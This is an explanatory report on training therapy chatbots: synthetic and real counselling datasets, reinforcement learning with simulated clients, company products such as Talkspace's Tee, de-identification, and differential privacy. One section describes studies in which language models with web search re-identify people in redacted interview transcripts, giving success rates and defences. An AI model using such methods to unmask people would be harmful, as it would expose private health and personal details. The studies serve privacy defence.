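Mandal and colleagues made a fairer comparison by fine-tuning the same base model, Llama 3 8B, on four synthetic datasets. Their own, Graph2Counsel, has 760 sessions based on diagrams of how real patients' thoughts, feelings and actions affected one another. The others were SQPsychConv (2,090 dialogues), MAGneT (442) and CACTUS. GPT-4o rated each model's answers to 100 mental health questions. The Graph2Counsel model averaged 4.29 out of 5, and the CACTUS model came last with 3.90, although it was trained on about 40 times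 as many conversations.

The datasets differ in size, content and length, so the test can't show why Graph2Counsel did better. Information about real patients may have helped. Graph2Counsel and SQPsychConv both start from such information, and the models trained on them scored 3.81 and 3.80 out of 4 in whole sessions with simulated clients. The models trained on CACTUS and MAGneT, which start from client profiles written by crowd workers, scored 3.58 and 3.26.

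A model may also need to learn the order of steps in a session. In *PSY-STEP*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) used 6,425 generated CBT dialogues in which the counsellor follows an ordered list of actions. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to plan a session and then decide at each turn whether to repeat the current action or move to the next. For preference tuning, the model wrote ten possible replies at a time, GPT-4o scored them, and the two best and two worst became the preferred and rejected examples.

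GPT-4o rated the resulting sessions with simulated clients on six counselling skills, each from 0 to 6. The finished model averaged 5.18, the version without preference tuning 5.14, and the version without the planning components 4.35. Most of the benefit therefore came from the explicit plan, and imitating dialogues was not enough to achieve it. If models trained without real sessions mainly fail to learn the order of a counsellor's moves, developers may be able to restore some of that order with a plan.

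### When patient data must stay on local machines

Privacy rules can determine which models write the training data. *Roleplaying with Structure* started from questionnaires that 2,090 people in two German cities, some with depression and some without, had completed for an earlier research project. The records contained no names or other direct identifiers, but the terms of access required researchers to keep them in controlled, audited environments, so the team couldn't send them to OpenAI or to Microsoft's cloud service. Instead, it used seven open models that it could run on its own machines. Each model wrote a full set of conversations, and together these sets make up SQPsychConv.

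Quality may depend on which model generates the conversations. Two therapists rated five conversations from each of the seven models, and the average scores for the simulated therapist ranged from 11.3 to 15.3 out of 18. Five conversations per model are too few for the exact ranking to be reliable.

Using only open models doesn't seem to have made the data worse than GPT-4o's. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each set and compared one of the resulting models with CAMEL, a version of Llama 3 8B trained on CACTUS, which GPT-4o had written. Therapists who didn't know which model had written each reply preferred the model trained on SQPsychConv to both CAMEL and the original Llama. But they judged only single replies, to prompts designed to expose weaknesses in mental health chatbots.

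The trained models did worse on knowledge tests, however. On multiple-choice questions from a counselling exam, the original Llama scored 0.54 out of 1 when it answered without writing out its reasoning. The versions trained on SQPsychConv scored 0.42 to 0.51, and CAMEL scored 0.35. Learning to talk more like a therapist can therefore make a model worse at answering questions about therapy, which is further evidence that the two abilities are separate.

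Mandal and colleagues found a way to use GPT-4o with information from confidential sessions. They ran an open model locally to list the techniques therapists used in the real transcripts, and clinicians checked diagrams of the patients' psychology for identifying details. GPT-4o received only these abstractions and wrote new conversations from them. This method lets developers use a stronger model, but it doesn't preserve the way the patients spoke.

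### Real and generated sessions on the same model

The clearest test of synthetic data would be to train one copy of a model on complete real sessions and another on generated sessions of similar length and subject. *PSY-STEP* and *Roleplaying with Structure* come closest, because both also fine-tuned a Llama model on Psych8k, a set of question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4 made from real sessions. Neither study tests what a model would learn from the original conversations.

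Models trained on Psych8k and CACTUS from the same base model got nearly equal scores overall. In the sessions Lee and colleagues tested, the Psych8k model averaged 4.87 across six skills and the CACTUS model averaged 4.93. The CACTUS model scored higher on understanding the client's concerns (4.51 compared with 4.01). The simulated clients rated the Psych8k model slightly more helpful (3.41 out of 5 compared with 3.33).

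In *Roleplaying with Structure*, the therapists preferred the SQPsychConv model's replies to the Psych8k model's, though they often rated the two as tied. One prompt came from a parent whose adult daughter had asked for space. The Psych8k model's reply was advice to respect her wishes and find a healthier balance, while the SQPsychConv model's was a question about what being "involved" meant to the parent. One therapist preferred the question, because a therapist should explore the problem before giving an answer. The other preferred the advice, because a parent who has trouble with boundaries may need to be told clearly that boundaries matter.

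The format of Psych8k may have encouraged the advice, because a model that learns from isolated pairs has to offer its help in one reply. Training on whole conversations would let it ask a question and wait for the answer. These results therefore leave open whether complete real sessions would train a model better than generated ones.

### Learning from a simulated client's reactions

Reinforcement learning requires developers to score the quality of therapy numerically. For *TherapyGym*, two licensed CBT practitioners rated 116 simulated conversations on the same standard scale of CBT skills that other researchers use to assess therapists. The researchers used these ratings to choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an automatic judge. Its ranking of the conversations correlated at 0.56 with the practitioners' ranking, about the same as the practitioners' correlation with each other.

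Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters (adjustable internal weights), then practised on clients played by another small model, Gemma 3 4B. The researchers had expanded 106 client profiles into 13,093 to give it enough variety. Each conversation had up to ten turns. Claude scored nine skills from 0 to 6 and checked for four safety violations: giving medical advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or difficulty in coping with daily life. The reward for a conversation d was

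R(d) = Σ wᵢ · sᵢ(d)/6 − Σ λⱼ · vⱼ(d)

Here sᵢ is the score for skill i, and vⱼ is 1 if violation j occurred and 0 if it didn't. The weights wᵢ and λⱼ set how much each skill and violation counts. If every weight were 1, a conversation that scored 3 on all nine skills would get 4.5 points. If the model also ignored a suicidal remark, the total would fall to 3.5.

The model held four conversations with each client, and training made the replies in the better-scoring conversations more likely. Every reply in a conversation received the same credit, so an early question could earn credit for what the client revealed later. This isn't possible when a judge rates single replies. The drawback is that a careless remark in a good conversation also received credit.

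Clinicians then rated conversations without knowing which came from the trained model. The average skill score rose from 0.10 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average rate of safety violations fell 47%, from 0.38 to 0.20. Failure to address a crisis fell from about half of the conversations to a fifth, but failure to address abuse stayed at a fifth. The team held out only 20 client profiles for validation, so these rates probably rest on few conversations.

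Training made the model safer only when it included the safety penalty. Claude's measure of violations fell from 0.38 before training to 0.13 with the penalty, but rose slightly, to 0.43, when the researchers removed the penalty and rewarded skill alone.

*TherapyGym*'s project page shows how training changed the model's replies. When a client says that keeping a journal sometimes brings back fear, the untrained model suggests grounding or breathing exercises, while the trained one asks where in the body the client feels the fear. Later, the trained model proposes a small experiment for the week, sitting with someone called Ivan for five minutes without talking. The untrained model never proposes anything like this. Chatbots rarely start exercises on their own, and the training only partly corrected that. The model's score for setting tasks between sessions rose from zero to 0.27, but this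 was still its weakest skill.

The reward also left out guided discovery, because the practitioners agreed too little when they rated it. The GPT models that Iftikhar and colleagues tested were weak at this skill. A skill that experts can't rate consistently is hard to teach by reinforcement learning, even if it matters in practice.

The training brought a very small model to about the level of much larger ones that were given only instructions. Claude rated the trained model 0.59, while OpenAI's o3-mini and Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored 0.65 and 0.61. The study did not test whether the same training would improve the larger models.

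### Self-play in medicine

Google trained AMIE, its experimental system for interviewing patients and suggesting diagnoses, on synthetic conversations as well as real ones. Its developers said in 2024 that their transcripts of real consultations covered too few medical conditions and were full of interruptions, slang and references that only the people in the room would understand. More recordings might have filled some of the gaps in coverage, but they would have been just as messy.

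The developers' solution was self-play, in which AMIE practised on a simulated patient. In an inner loop, a critic model commented on the conversation, and AMIE used the comments to improve its next attempt. In an outer loop, the developers fine-tuned AMIE on the improved conversations, then repeated the process with the new version.

AMIE has since interviewed real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 adults exchanged messages with it before an urgent care appointment. Supervisors watched every conversation live and never had to stop one under the study's safety criteria. Patients were highly satisfied, and their attitudes towards AI improved.

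Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (October 2026) announced the publication of what appears to be the same study. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) gives a slightly lower number of patients and reports that physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. Even with no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate of stops could be as high as about 3%.

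*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) reports a pilot with patient actors that compared AMIE with primary care doctors. Automatic scoring of how well they took a medical history gave AMIE 78% and the doctors 58% in typed consultations, but about 78% to both in spoken ones. AMIE's lead in text may therefore be due more to doctors' unfamiliarity with typing to patients than to its own skill. Neither study included a version of AMIE without self-play, so they can't show how much the simulated consultations contributed.

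### Models that write, learn from and judge the data

When related models write the training data and judge the results, a high score may mean only that the trained model has learned their preferences. In *PSY-STEP*, GPT-4o mini wrote most of the dialogues, and GPT-4o discarded every dialogue it scored 4 or below on any item of the CBT scale. GPT-4o also played the clients, chose the preferred replies, and rated the finished model on skills from the same scale. It gave this small model an average counselling score of 5.18, compared with 4.11 for itself.

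When Lee and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 2.0 Flash as both client and judge, the small model still won. Three human experts also preferred it when they compared 150 sample dialogues with those of GPT-4o and the Psych8k and CACTUS models. In a separate check, a majority of three human evaluators agreed with GPT-4o about which of two replies was better in 79 of 100 cases, where chance would give about 50. Circularity may therefore have made the small model's advantage look larger, but it can't explain all of it.

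Using a judge from another company is a weaker check than it seems, because models tend to agree with one another, and the second may repeat the first one's mistakes. In *Roleplaying with Structure*, four models from three companies rated the same conversations as the therapists. The models' ratings correlated more strongly with one another than with the therapists' ratings. The models' average scores for the seven generators all fell between 15.8 and 16.8 out of 18, while the therapists gave one generator only 11.3.

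A test can be circular even before anyone trains a model on its data. *Thousand Voices of Trauma* (BN, Mattioli and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,000 exposure therapy conversations written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude also rated the client's distress at each stage of therapy, and other models were scored against its ratings. Mistral Large came closest, with an average correlation of 0.80. A model that recognised distress better than Claude would be penalised wherever the two disagreed. If a developer fine-tuned a model on these conversations, a higher score might show only that it had learned to rate distress as Claude does.

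Expert review of the data doesn't solve this problem. Seven therapists read two of the sessions Claude wrote. They found the patients' stories detailed, but three rated the sessions not appropriate and the other four rated them only somewhat appropriate. BN and colleagues nevertheless describe the review as validating the dataset.

The table separates the judgements of models and automatic tests from those of human experts.

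| Project | Model trained | Training material | Result from models or automatic tests | Human judgement of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounselTraj | Qwen3.5-9B | 10,964 dialogues by GPT-5.5 | 4.70 out of 5 for whole sessions; best rival 3.82 | None; psychology students compared only dialogues, which another model had written |
| Graph2Counsel | Llama 3 8B | 760 dialogues by GPT-4o | 4.29 out of 5 for single replies; rivals 3.90 to 4.12 | None; clinicians ranked only the dialogues |
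| PSY-STEP | Llama 3.1 8B | 6,425 dialogues, mostly by GPT-4o mini, and preferences from GPT-4o | 5.18 out of 6 for whole sessions; GPT-4o 4.11 | Experts preferred it to three rivals |
| SQPsychConv | Llama 3 8B | 2,090 dialogues from each of seven open models | Exam score fell from 0.54 to between 0.42 and 0.51 | Therapists preferred its single replies to three rivals' |
| TherapyGym | Qwen3-4B | Practice with clients played by Gemma 3 4B, scored by Claude | Skill rose from 0.16 to 0.59 | Skill rose from 0.10 to 0.60 |

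TherapyGym has the best protection against circularity. Models from three different companies played the therapist, the client and the judge, and clinicians measured almost the same improvement as Claude did. For CounselTraj, students compared generated dialogues with sessions from professional books. They preferred the book sessions in 46% of judgements and the generated ones in 28%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the dialogues in that comparison, so the students didn't directly rate the ones that GPT-5.5 wrote for training.

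Clinicians who read a transcript can spot bad replies, but they can't tell how a real person would have answered the good ones. Generated clients explain themselves readily, so a question that draws a revealing answer from one of them might get little from a real client. All five projects used test conversations with simulated clients or prompts written for the purpose. AMIE is the only system here whose developers tested it on people who had come for help.

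## Training on real sessions with identities removed

Simulated clients can't show a model how a real person would have answered a good question. Online therapy companies hold millions of such answers, and some say they have trained chatbots on records of real care after removing names. Their statements don't show that the chatbots behave better as a result. Removing names also protects clients less than it used to, because a language model with web search can sometimes work out who is speaking.

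### Talkspace's Tee

Talkspace sells therapy by text, audio and video, and American health insurers pay for most of it. In June 2026 it launched Tee, a chatbot for adults. Talkspace (2026) calls Tee "fine-tuned", which suggests that the company adapted an existing model.

Talkspace's chief executive, Jon Cohen, has given two figures for the amount of training data that are hard to reconcile. Fierce Healthcare's *Talkspace sees big opportunities to lead AI in mental health* quotes him telling investors in autumn 2025 that the model had been trained on "hundreds of millions of anonymized therapy transcripts". Later in the same call, he said "hundreds of millions of tokens" from transcripts. An hour of therapy contains thousands of tokens, so the first figure implies thousands of times more data than the second.

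Only the token figure is plausible. Talkspace completed 432,000 insurance-covered sessions that quarter, and at that rate it would take more than a century to reach 200 million sessions. Cohen has also said the company's whole archive contains 140 million messages and 8 billion words, according to Proof News' *Woman's Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court*.

In August 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce reported that Talkspace had built Tee on about 450 million "therapy-related pieces of data", including diagnoses, interventions, treatment goals and appointment notes. If a piece is a token, this agrees with Cohen's second figure and comes to about 340 million words, or 4% of the archive. If a piece is a database entry, much of the material may not be conversation. A treatment goal records what the therapist and client decided, but a model can't learn from it how they reached that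 decision.

The Chamber of Commerce also reported that users had consented to share the data. According to Proof News, users agree to a privacy policy in which Talkspace mentions using chat, audio and video communication to "develop new products". Residents of the European Union can opt out of some processing. Americans have no similar option, though they can ask Talkspace to delete their data. In the policy, Talkspace tells people who are uncomfortable with its terms not to use the service. In 2022, the company's chief legal officer assured three US senators that treatment data was "strictly used for therapeutic purposes". It is debatable whether building a chatbot to sell to the public is a therapeutic purpose.

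The evidence about Tee's behaviour comes from Talkspace's own tests. Cohen told investors that the model was 50% better than general-purpose models at identifying and responding to high-risk behaviour, and scored 47% higher on a scale of cognitive therapy skills. Users were three times as satisfied with it as with the model it was based on. These percentages are hard to interpret without the underlying scores, because even a rise from 1 to 1.47 on a six-point scale would be a 47% gain. Clinicians also helped train the model, so even a large improvement wouldn't show how much the client records had helped. The launch announcement lists safety features but gives no figures on whether users' symptoms improve.

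### Lyra Health and Slingshot AI

Two other companies disclose less about their data. Lyra Health, which provides therapy through employers, began piloting its chatbot in October 2025. Lyra Health (2025) says the product is built on more than a decade of experience and mentions 23 peer-reviewed studies, but these examined Lyra's existing care rather than the new chatbot. In its published principles, the company says it trained the AI on "high-quality data linked to proven clinical outcomes", which could mean session transcripts, or notes, questionnaires or treatment manuals.

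Slingshot AI says it trained its chatbot, Ash, on "one of the largest and most diverse datasets" of behavioural health ever assembled. The company's clinicians then fine-tuned the model. Nebius, which supplied the computing power, describes the training stages on its page *Training Ash, Slingshot AI's foundation LLM for psychology*, but does not say where the original data came from or what the people in it had agreed to.

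According to Nebius, clinical experts compared thousands of pairs of responses for the reinforcement learning that followed, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences. Slingshot gave this model's scores the most weight and combined them with another model's judgements and with signals from Ash's users, such as their ratings, the language they used and whether they came back to the app.

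Ash therefore learns partly from how real people react. But people may return to an app because it helps them or because they depend on it. Therapists usually hope clients will eventually stop needing sessions, so return visits are a doubtful measure of success.

ClearHealthCosts (2026) reports that Slingshot and researchers from New York University studied 300 users, whose anxiety, depression and loneliness improved. Nebius, describing what appears to be the same study, says 76% of users reported less depression after ten weeks and 77% had lower anxiety. These percentages include people who would have improved anyway, as many did on the Therabot trial's waitlist. They also measure the effect of the whole app, so they are weak evidence about the data used to train it.

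### Replacing the client's half of the conversation

Qiu and Lan (2025) built *PsyDial*, a Chinese dataset that combines real counsellors with generated clients. They replaced all the clients' words because they judged that no available software could reliably find every identifying detail in counselling talk.

For each session, a search program compared the client's original words with 5,016 public help-seeking posts and picked the three most similar. GPT-4o then wrote three versions of the client's side, each guided by one post and the counsellor's real turns. In the final step, which used only the first version, a model revised the counsellor's side. GPT-4o never received the clients' original words, in keeping with the platform's consent terms.

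Qiu and Lan fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, separately on the original sessions and on each rebuilt set. The resulting models wrote replies for 101 dialogues from counselling textbooks, and GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 5.

| Source of the replies | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Model trained on the original sessions | 3.38 |
| Models trained on sessions with only the client's turns replaced | 3.20 to 3.22 |
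| Model trained on sessions with the client's turns replaced and the counsellor's revised | 3.55 |
| Counsellors in the textbooks | 3.42 |

GPT-4o compared replies in pairs. It chose the reply from the model trained on the original sessions about 62% of the time, and the reply from a model trained on sessions where only the client's words had been replaced about 33% of the time. A good reply depends on what the client has just said, so when only the client's words are replaced, the model learns from answers to questions or feelings that are no longer there.

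The revised sessions seem to have trained the model better than the originals. GPT-4o chose between pairs of replies, and licensed counsellors agreed substantially with its choices, so they weren't arbitrary. But the use of GPT-4o as judge may account for some of the difference. Qiu and Lan found that language models used as judges rate longer replies higher, and the revision had lengthened the average counsellor turn from 24.3 to 31.1 characters. It had also reduced the number of different words the counsellors used by about a third.

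Real sessions were also not obviously better than fully generated ones. CPsyCounX, a model trained on dialogues that a language model had written from counselling reports, scored 3.49 on the same test. It was built differently and writes longer replies, which makes a direct comparison difficult. The main experiment has no score for Qwen2.5-7B before fine-tuning, so it can't show how much training on real sessions improved the model.

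Replacing every client turn protects privacy much better than deleting names. Counsellors still repeat parts of a client's story when they reflect it back, but experts who compared 500 rebuilt sessions with the originals found that no private information had carried over. This is good evidence against obvious leaks, although experts checking for private details may miss ordinary ones that could identify a client in combination.

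### How a life story identifies someone

A more common approach keeps the client's words but replaces identifying details. *Testing the Utility of Using Large Language Models to Create Personalized Networks* (2025) describes a study of 77 therapy sessions in which researchers replaced these details with labels such as HUSBAND, HOMETOWN and YEAR. A reader of the transcripts could still learn what a client's husband did without learning his name.

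Ordinary facts become identifying when they are combined. Suppose a client is a teacher, had a twin who died, and moved from Ohio to Oregon in 2019. In a country of 250 million adults, let 1 in 50 be teachers, 1 in 1,000 have lost a twin, and 1 in 5,000 have made that move that year. If these facts are independent, the expected number of people who match all three is

250,000,000 × 1/50 × 1/1,000 × 1/5,000 = 1

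These frequencies are invented. But all three facts could remain in a transcript de-identified under the American checklist, which permits states and years, and an hour of therapy contains many more facts.

Even when the details of a session fit only one person, a reader has to connect them to a name to identify the client. The reader might find the name by combining public sources, such as an obituary and a school's staff page, or might already know the client. A former husband, for example, could recognise an account of his own divorce without looking anything up.

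Paraphrasing a case history doesn't necessarily hide the patient's identity. In *Anonpsy* (2026), psychiatrists compared original psychiatric case histories with rewritten ones. In one example, all five psychiatrists considered a language model's paraphrase easier to recognise than a version produced by the paper's own method, which changes the story's structure more deliberately. A rater gave another rewritten case a risk score of only 2 out of 5 but remarked that "the patient comes to mind even though the details differ."

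Wang, Keedy and colleagues also measured how accurately GPT-5.4 could infer the 21 personal facts in their simulated mental health chats. When it found evidence for a fact, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. On average, it recovered about 7 of the 21 facts. All but one conversation exposed at least one sensitive fact about the user's mental health.

In the worst case, the model got 11 facts right on the first guess and 15 when allowed three guesses. It could describe a 43-year-old woman in a medical profession who lived with her child, had been diagnosed with anxiety and depression, and had recently received counselling. Allowing three guesses made some facts trivially easy, since one of the distress scales had only three levels. Longer conversations revealed only slightly more than short ones, and people in greater distress were no more exposed than others.

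People in counselling may be easier to identify than these simulated users, who mentioned few background details. The model found evidence of the person's region in 0.4% of the simulated chats and 12% of the counselling videos, and evidence of their education in 28% of the chats and 60% of the videos.

### Language models as investigators

Researchers have tested whether models can find the names of people in redacted transcripts, mostly using interviews about work. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, in which an AI interviewer had asked professionals how they used AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. A model with web search matched six of these to specific publications, some of which had a single author. Each attempt took about four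 minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

Several scientists revealed details gradually as the interviewer asked follow-up questions, and together those details made the project recognisable. Therapists also ask open questions and follow up on the answers, so a skilful session may be harder to anonymise than a poor one.

Anthropic told Li that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it considered the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the general interview script included a statement that nothing participants shared would be personally attributed to them, which a participant could reasonably have understood as a promise of anonymity.

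Other attempts on the same interviews had similar results. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues identified 9 of 33 scientists and also re-identified users of online forums with high precision. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) found evidence pointing to a person or small group in 53 of the 1,250 interviews. In *AgentDoxx* (October 2026), Wen and Li reported 43 matches, or 3.4%, after several rounds of checking. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the interviewees, so these studies can't determine how many matches were wrong or how many people they missed.

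Wen and Li therefore built a test with known answers. They generated 822 interviews based on public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. The five most successful model setups named the right person in 47 to 48% of interviews. Three openly available models did so in 15 to 28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training. A company can't prevent such identification by blocking searches, and anyone can run these models without a commercial service's safeguards.

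The models' high-confidence answers were also much more likely to be correct. Across six setups with web search, 18 to 45% of all the names they proposed were correct, compared with 89 to 97% of those they proposed with high confidence. An attacker with thousands of transcripts could ignore the uncertain guesses and still identify many people.

Wen and Li then tested defences on 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved. The table shows the average success rate of 12 model setups.

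| Change to the interview | Share of characters changed | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Names and similar identifiers masked | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Identifiers masked, then text paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Revealing passages found by a trained model and removed | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| True details replaced with plausible false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After standard masking, at least one model still identified 85.3% of these people. Using false details protected identities much better, though some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. This defence may suit training data better than research data. A psychologist studying bereavement needs to know who died, but a chatbot can still learn how to respond to grief from a transcript that consistently changes a brother to a cousin.

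The 47 to 48% figure doesn't represent the risk for an average therapy client. The people in the test had chosen to be public, while most clients' marriages and panic attacks aren't described online. However, people who know a client could also identify them. None of these interview experiments measured what an employer, relative or former partner could recognise, and those people may have the strongest reasons to look.

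Wrong answers can cause harm too. When the right name appeared in the search results but the model chose a different answer, it named another specific person 82% of the time. With a therapy transcript, someone who had never been a client could be wrongly linked to another person's addiction or affair.

### When people learn how their words were used

People can object to the use of their conversations even when nobody identifies them. Crisis Text Line, an American charity that supports people by text message, shared anonymised conversations with Loris, a customer-service software company it had helped create and had a financial stake in. The charity said it had removed identifying details and that texters received a link to terms of service disclosing the sharing. After Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022, critics said a person in crisis can't be expected to study terms of service.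 Within days, the charity stopped sharing data and asked Loris to delete what it had.

People had written to a charity for help, and their words were used to help develop a commercial customer service product. That could damage trust even if no texter's identity leaked. Removing identities doesn't address the objection, which is to how the conversations were used.

A similar problem arose in England with Foresight, a model built to predict patients' future health. Researchers trained it on de-identified National Health Service records covering about 57 million people, inside a secure NHS computing environment. The records were of health events, not conversations. In June 2025, NHS England paused the project after doctors' representatives complained that they hadn't known general practice data collected for Covid-19 research was being used to train an AI model. Their complaint was about permission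 and oversight, which a secure computing environment doesn't provide.

A lawsuit reported by Proof News shows a different risk, that of keeping full transcripts. A nurse practitioner lost her job in 2021, late in pregnancy, and used Talkspace to discuss her worries about money, work and her marriage. She later sued her former employer for discrimination. Her therapist agreed to testify for her, and the employer's lawyers then obtained a court order for her records, including every message she had sent the therapist. The judge ruled for the employer, finding too little support for her claim.

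This disclosure happened in court and did not involve training a model. De-identifying a copy for training wouldn't have protected her, because the original would still have carried her name. Talkspace would have needed to store messages for a while to run a text-based service. But a company that wants conversations for future products has a reason to keep them longer, and the therapist was shocked by how much material there was. In an ordinary practice, the employer might have obtained only a few sentences of notes per session.

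As AI scribes spread, more clinics may hold records of real sessions. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports privacy concerns among patients and practitioners.

### The dispute over access

Supporters of training on real sessions point out that people already confide in chatbots. Cohen says that millions discuss their mental health each week with systems that "were never built for it", and that they need a safe alternative. He presents Talkspace's model as a way to extend clinicians' reach without replacing them. Qiu and Lan argue that an effective counselling model needs long conversations between real clients and counsellors, because public datasets contain mostly short or simulated ones.

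Linda Michaels, a psychologist who co-founded the Psychotherapy Action Network, calls the same practice "taking advantage of vulnerable people at a vulnerable time of their life." She has been in conflict with Talkspace since 2019, when it sued her and her co-authors for libel over a letter criticising its practices. A court dismissed the case on jurisdictional grounds. Tori Noble, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that anonymised information is easy to re-identify and that HIPAA doesn't protect people enough. Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist and bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, is concerned about consent, because therapists learn to explain what a client is agreeing to, whereas users of an app "just click it."

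Better consent procedures would answer part of this criticism without ending the use of real sessions. Mor Naim and colleagues report that both clients and therapists could opt out of having Eleos, the note-taking company, process their sessions. A company could go further by asking for separate consent to model training after treatment has ended, when refusing can't affect a client's care. It would get fewer sessions this way, and the clients who agreed might differ from those who refused.

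The case for access also depends on original sessions training better models than rebuilt ones, which its supporters have yet to show. If a few thousand rebuilt sessions train a model as well as the originals, as PsyDial's scores suggest, there is less reason to expose the originals. Talkspace could help settle the question by training one model on its transcripts and another on altered versions, then having clinicians compare the two models without knowing which is which.

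The re-identification experiments apply most directly to published or shared transcripts. A company that trains a model privately exposes the transcripts to fewer readers, but the model may memorise parts of its training data and repeat them to a stranger. Removing names makes such a leak less harmful, but it sets no mathematical limit on how much the model can reveal about any one client.

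## Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of training, and the limit holds against every attack, including ones not yet invented. Developers achieve it by adding random noise during training. The noise hides what is peculiar to one client, but it also hides anything else that appears in only a few sessions, such as a good response to an unusual crisis.

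### What the guarantee promises

Suppose a clinic could train a model on its sessions twice, once with a particular client's record and once without it. Training involves chance, so either run could produce many different models. Let D and D′ be the two datasets, M the training procedure, and S any set of possible models, such as all those that would reveal the name of the client's brother. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets that differ in one record and for every set S,

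Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The formula also holds when the two datasets are swapped, so a record can neither raise nor lower the chance of any outcome by much more than a factor of e^ε. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. The number δ is an allowance, usually tiny, for cases in which the factor doesn't hold.

Differential privacy protects clients only from the consequences of having their sessions in the training data. If a model learns from thousands of other clients' sessions that people who have lost a twin often dread their birthdays, it can guess this about a client who lost a twin whether or not her own sessions were included.

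The protection a budget gives weakens quickly as ε grows, because ε is an exponent. The factor e^ε is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 1,097 at ε = 7. Suppose a model trained without the client's record has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing some detail about her by luck. Leaving δ aside, adding her record could raise that chance to at most 2.7 in 10,000 at ε = 1, or about 11% at ε = 7. If the chance without her record were 1 in 1,000, the bound at ε = 7 would exceed 100% and rule nothing out. Real leakage is usually far below the bound, but at ε = 7 a client can take little reassurance from the mathematical guarantee alone.

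The guarantee covers one record at a time, and the developer decides what counts as a record. Suppose a client has 20 sessions in the data, each protected at ε = 0.5. Removing one session can change a probability by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. Removing all 20 can change it by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, so the guarantee for the client weakens to ε = 10. The allowance δ also grows, so a δ of 1 in 100,000 for one session becomes about 1 in 3 for all 20. A developer can avoid this by treating everything from one client as a single record, but training then needs more noise or fewer steps to stay within the same budget.

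### How the training works

In ordinary training, the procedure computes a gradient for each example. This is a list of numbers, one for each adjustable weight in the model, that gives the direction in which changing the weights would make the example's text more probable. The private version, known as DP-SGD, changes what happens to the gradients before they reach the model:

1. Draw a random batch of records.
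2. Compute the gradient of each record separately.
3. Clip each gradient, which means shortening it to length C if it is longer and keeping its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add random noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum.
6. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.
7. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total, and stop when the total reaches the budget.

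Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, write the noisy gradient, in slightly different notation, as

ḡ = (1/|B|) · [ Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + N(0, σ²C²I) ]

where B is the batch, gᵢ is the gradient of record i, and N stands for the noise. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, while one of length 0.5 stays as it is. No record can then move the sum by more than C, and the noise obscures a shift of that size. Random batches help too, because an outsider can't tell whether a given client was in any particular one.

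Computing every gradient separately is slow. Das, Kolling and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, report that private training can take up to 20 times as long as ordinary training.

### Why rare responses are hard to learn

Suppose one session in each batch shows a counsellor responding well to a client who is thinking about suicide, and the other sessions contain nothing relevant. That session can push the model towards the response by at most C, while the noise in that direction has a typical size of σC. If σ is 1 and the session pushes by the full C, about one update in six will still move the model the wrong way. If 100 sessions in the batch showed the same kind of response, they could push by up to 100C against the same amount of noise.

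Repetition makes a pattern easier to learn despite the noise. Over 100 batches, the useful updates can add up to 100C, while the random noise partly cancels and reaches only about 10σC. But each step uses some of the privacy budget, so a developer who wants more steps within the same budget has to raise σ. The algorithm also can't distinguish a rare skill from a personal secret. If a single session contains both, clipping and noise suppress both.

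Very large batches are the main remedy. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, using about 518,000 text sequences per batch and a σ of about 0.61. A pattern found in 1 of every 100,000 sequences would appear about five times in each batch, and those five examples could shift the summed gradient by up to 5C, against noise of 0.61C. Counselling archives are much smaller. Eleos, the note-taking company, had 22,337 transcripts, and a batch that included most of them at every step would lose the protection that random sampling gives. Private training therefore suits a company with millions of sessions better than a single clinic, unless clinics combine it with federated training.

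*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a fact must appear in the training data for a differentially private model to learn it. The researchers invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes through the data. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. At ε = 13 and below, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times in total.

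GPT-2 is small and old, and a much larger dataset would probably lower these thresholds. An invented capital is also harder to learn than a way of talking, because nothing in the model's earlier training makes it more likely. A current model's training data already includes plenty about suicide prevention, so private sessions might only need to strengthen a response the model can already give.

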